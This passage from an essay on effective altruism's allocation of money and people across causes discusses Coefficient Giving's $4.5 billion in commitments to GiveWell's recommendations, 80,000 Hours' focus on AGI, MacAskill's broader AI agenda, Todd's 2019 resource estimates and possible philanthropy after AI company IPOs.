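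Within a worldview, Coefficient Giving's method is closer to the allocation formula. It describes itself as historically "marginalist", meaning that it tries to make the next dollar equally valuable within cause areas and sometimes across them. But this method could easily have missed many of the funder's best grants, because there was nothing to fund until staff had recruited a founder or helped build an organisation.

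Grantmaking takes a lot of staff time, which may limit AI safety more than money does. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical safety team published a detailed call for proposals and shortened its approval process, which helped it make more than 200 grants that year. Even so, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because grantmakers must choose between expanding existing organisations and creating new ones that could absorb much more money later. Some of the people it wants to hire as grantmakers could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety projects, aims to create more projects to fund.

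### The $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations

Coefficient Giving's largest recent decisions concern global health. They are unusually informative because it published its reasons each time.

| Announced | Commitment to GiveWell's recommendations | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $175 million for 2026 | To make the next grant about equally good at both organisations |
| July 2026 | $1 billion for 2026, including the first $175 million | More giving expected in future, so more spending now |
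| November 2026 | A further $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 | The donors' wish to spend faster |

*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains that Coefficient Giving set the sum mainly by comparing the two organisations' funding bars, the lowest cost-effectiveness each will accept. The comparison depended on a conversion rate that Coefficient Giving had recently revised. The two organisations had scored a sample of each other's grants and agreed closely about GiveWell's. But Coefficient Giving's estimates for its own grants were roughly three times as high as GiveWell's, so it gave both sets of estimates equal weight, which lowered the scores of its own grants. Together with a change in how Coefficient Giving counted health benefits, this made GiveWell's grants look 44 per cent better. At the old rate, GiveWell's marginal grant would have fallen well below Coefficient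 Giving's bar.

The December commitment to GiveWell was a little over 10 per cent of expected giving for 2026, close to the 2018 figure for straightforward charity. Seven months later, the commitment had grown to $1 billion. If the rest of the plan had stayed the same, GiveWell's share would have risen to about 40 per cent. Other budgets were also growing, so the true share is probably lower.

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains the increase partly by an expectation that Good Ventures and other donors would have much more to give in the coming years. Coefficient Giving wanted to fund good opportunities before they became crowded, and it doubled the most it would pay for a year of healthy life from about $50 to $100. It also thought advanced AI could, if all went well, make the world so rich that later donations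 would matter less. It did not cite greater confidence in the worldview behind global health as a reason for the increase.

So much of the extra money went to GiveWell because returns diminish more slowly there. The curve with an eta of 0.375 predicts the new bar fairly well. GiveWell directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year, when its bar was about eight times its benchmark (GiveWell, 2026). If it spent the full $1 billion plus $300 million from other donors, its budget would roughly triple, and the curve would put the bar at just over five times the benchmark. GiveWell had already lowered its bar to six, and Coefficient Giving's new bar was equivalent to 4.5.

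The formula cannot explain how fast the donors decided to spend. In July, Coefficient Giving called the increase a one-off surge. Four months later, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced commitments that brought the total to $4.5 billion over three years. Otis Reid, who leads the global health work, wrote that the increase was "driven primarily by Dustin and Cari's wish" to give faster. Reid thought the wish made sense for the reasons given in July.

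Staff capacity mattered as well, because Coefficient Giving can give GiveWell a large sum with little administrative work, and programmes that deliver vaccines or nets grow more easily than advocacy or research. Even so, grants lag behind commitments. Reid reported that by the end of November, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants in 2026, worth about $373 million, a little over a third of that year's commitment.

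Berger and Reid disagree about whether worldview diversification is an extra reason for these grants. Berger thinks that safer, better-evidenced work adds some useful variety to a portfolio of riskier bets, whereas Reid thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already covers that benefit, yet both supported the same sum. The principle therefore seems to have had little effect on the amount, which owes more to diminishing returns, the donors' hurry and the ease of scaling up. History and the judgement of a few people probably best explain the larger split between long-term and near-term work, since Open Philanthropy said as much in 2018 and has never replaced that judgement with a formula.

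### Organisations that concentrate

Many organisations don't try to cover several worldviews. GiveWell works on global health. The Survival and Flourishing Fund focuses on catastrophic risks and humanity's long-term resilience, but spreads its money widely within that field, and recommended 89 organisations for funding in 2025. Specialists like these can be part of a diversified community if others cover the remaining causes.

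A change at 80,000 Hours matters more for how people are divided, because the organisation influences where many of them work. In March 2025 it decided to focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert. Arden Koehler, who runs its web programme, gives a personal view of the new focus in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025). The case for the focus rests on the belief that how AI develops may profoundly shape the future. Koehler counts much more than technical safety as part of this work, including preventing a small group from seizing power with AI, reducing the risk of engineered pandemics and deciding how to treat digital minds.

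Koehler thinks the organisation should still teach the general ideas of effective altruism. Nobody has a reliable plan for making AI go well, so people in the field will have to change course repeatedly, and some of the hardest choices will be moral ones. A community that asks how to do the most good can also move on from AI if something else becomes more pressing.

In the comments, Holly Elmore objected that effective altruism's work on AI safety had become a talent programme for the AI company Anthropic. Elmore thought 80,000 Hours had encouraged people to seek powerful jobs in or close to AI companies, when those people should have been willing to do less glamorous work, such as rallying the public. Ben West replied that over 80 per cent of the people on the least glamorous AI safety projects he had worked on were effective altruists, while the share usually seemed to be under 25 per cent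 on the leading companies' Trust and Safety teams, which deal with misuse. Elmore accepted that there was plenty of useful work elsewhere but thought the companies still attracted most of the people. titotal added that safety researchers' values matter little if other people decide how companies build AI.

These objections concern which work on AI to do. Even if 80,000 Hours is right about AI, it could send too many people into the field if it supplies too many of the community's recruits. Suppose 60 of every 100 new people choose a career through an adviser who sends all of them into AI, and the ideal number for AI is 52. Other organisations can't correct this even if they send nobody into AI. If the adviser reaches only 20 of the 100, the others can bring the total to 52 by sending 32 of the remaining 80 into AI. So a specialist adviser needs to know how much of the community it influences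 as well as which cause is best.

### MacAskill's wider list

In October 2025 William MacAskill argued that effective altruism should work on a wider range of AI issues. He wanted the community to help the whole transition to a world with AGI go well, while continuing its work on global health, animals, AI safety and pandemics. The new areas would include the character of AI systems, their welfare and rights, AI-driven persuasion, AI-enabled coups by humans, and the governance of space.

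MacAskill suggested different shares for different activities. Perhaps 30 per cent or more of teaching material should cover causes beyond the four established ones, and perhaps half of the movement's online debate should be about the transition. About 15 per cent of people should work mainly on the new causes for now, rising to 30 per cent or more, and at least half should keep in mind that they might move to these causes within a few years. These are rough targets, and he doesn't derive them from credences. His main argument is that the new areas are about as important as technical alignment and pandemics but have far fewer people working on them. A technical safety researcher can join a well-run fellowship and then find a job that pays about $1 million a year including equity, while someone who wants to work on AI rights may find no organisation to join.

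The same neglect makes the proposal hard to carry out. MacAskill expects a period in which many people discuss these causes, a few build organisations, and most pursue other careers until there are organisations to join. He compares this with the state of work on AI takeover and pandemics around 2014. He also accepts that his main arguments will look weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, since preventing it would then matter more than everything else on the list.

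A commenter doubted that the new problems could be solved in time without a long pause in AI development. Progress on AI welfare, for example, may depend on understanding consciousness, and people who build careers on inadequate answers may later resist calls for a pause. MacAskill replied that partial progress is still valuable and that he also favours slowing down. His reply is convincing for problems where partial answers help, such as limiting who can control powerful AI, but less convincing where a confident wrong answer could be worse than none.

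### Where the money and people were

Benjamin Todd's estimate for 2019 is the most detailed one of how the community as a whole divides its money and people. Todd used grant records for the money and the Effective Altruism Survey for the people, counting about 2,360 of the most engaged members. To combine them, he valued a year of each person's work at $100,000.

| Area | Money | People | Combined |
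|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | 44% | 6% | 30% |
| Movement building, cause prioritisation and rationality | 6% | 38% | 18% |
| AI | 10% | 18% | 13% |
| Animal welfare | 13% | 9% | 12% |
| Biosecurity | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Everything else | 14% | 15% | 14% |

AI risk and biosecurity each received about $40 million, but AI risk had more than four times as many people. Anyone who looked only at grants would therefore have missed the community's strong preference for AI risk. Global health received a great deal of money but had few engaged members. That makes sense because a large workforce outside the movement already delivers health programmes, while few outsiders then worked on AI risk.

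The combined column is very sensitive to the value of labour. One commenter thought $400,000 a year was closer to the truth, since some people had turned down very high earnings to do this work. At that figure, global health falls from 30 to about 18 per cent and AI rises from 13 to about 16. Movement building and related work comes first with 28 per cent, though many people in that category were part-time volunteers.

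Community leaders surveyed in 2020 wanted 28 per cent of resources to go to AI and 9 per cent to global health, very different from Todd's combined figures. The leaders could influence where people worked, but a few large donors controlled most of the money, and few AI safety organisations could yet use it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full estimate for 2025 or 2026. Funding has changed since then, as Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants in 2025 were nearly four times Todd's figure for all AI funding. The number of people has grown too. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, began with a cohort of five and now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people. Over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, according to MATS figures cited by Coefficient Giving. But this growth doesn't show what share of the community's total resources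 goes to AI safety, and many of these people may not consider themselves part of effective altruism.

### Money from AI companies

New donors could soon matter more than any of these budgets. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) reported on a potential $40 billion a year in new giving that depended on two stock market listings. That is more than a thousand times the $36 million grant that supports Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The field would need many more organisations and managers to use even a small part of the money well.

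Anthropic went public in November. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. For every $1 trillion of Anthropic's value, the company's pledge is worth $50 billion, or about 50 times what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. But a pledge can take many years to become grants, and there is no public breakdown by cause yet. The donors' links to AI are weak evidence that they will favour AI safety.

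Some money from AI is already going to other causes. In October, the Against Malaria Foundation announced that part of the proceeds of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity investments would pay for mosquito nets (*Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*). The biggest firm commitment of the year, $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, depends partly on expected gains in assets that Coefficient Giving calls extremely volatile.

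If those gains disappear, causes unrelated to AI could lose funding too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft passed on an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that big donors such as Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, in addition to the employees who hold shares in their own companies. Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI progress had stalled. That may be true of AI safety, but malaria would kill just as many children after a crash, and there could be less money for nets.
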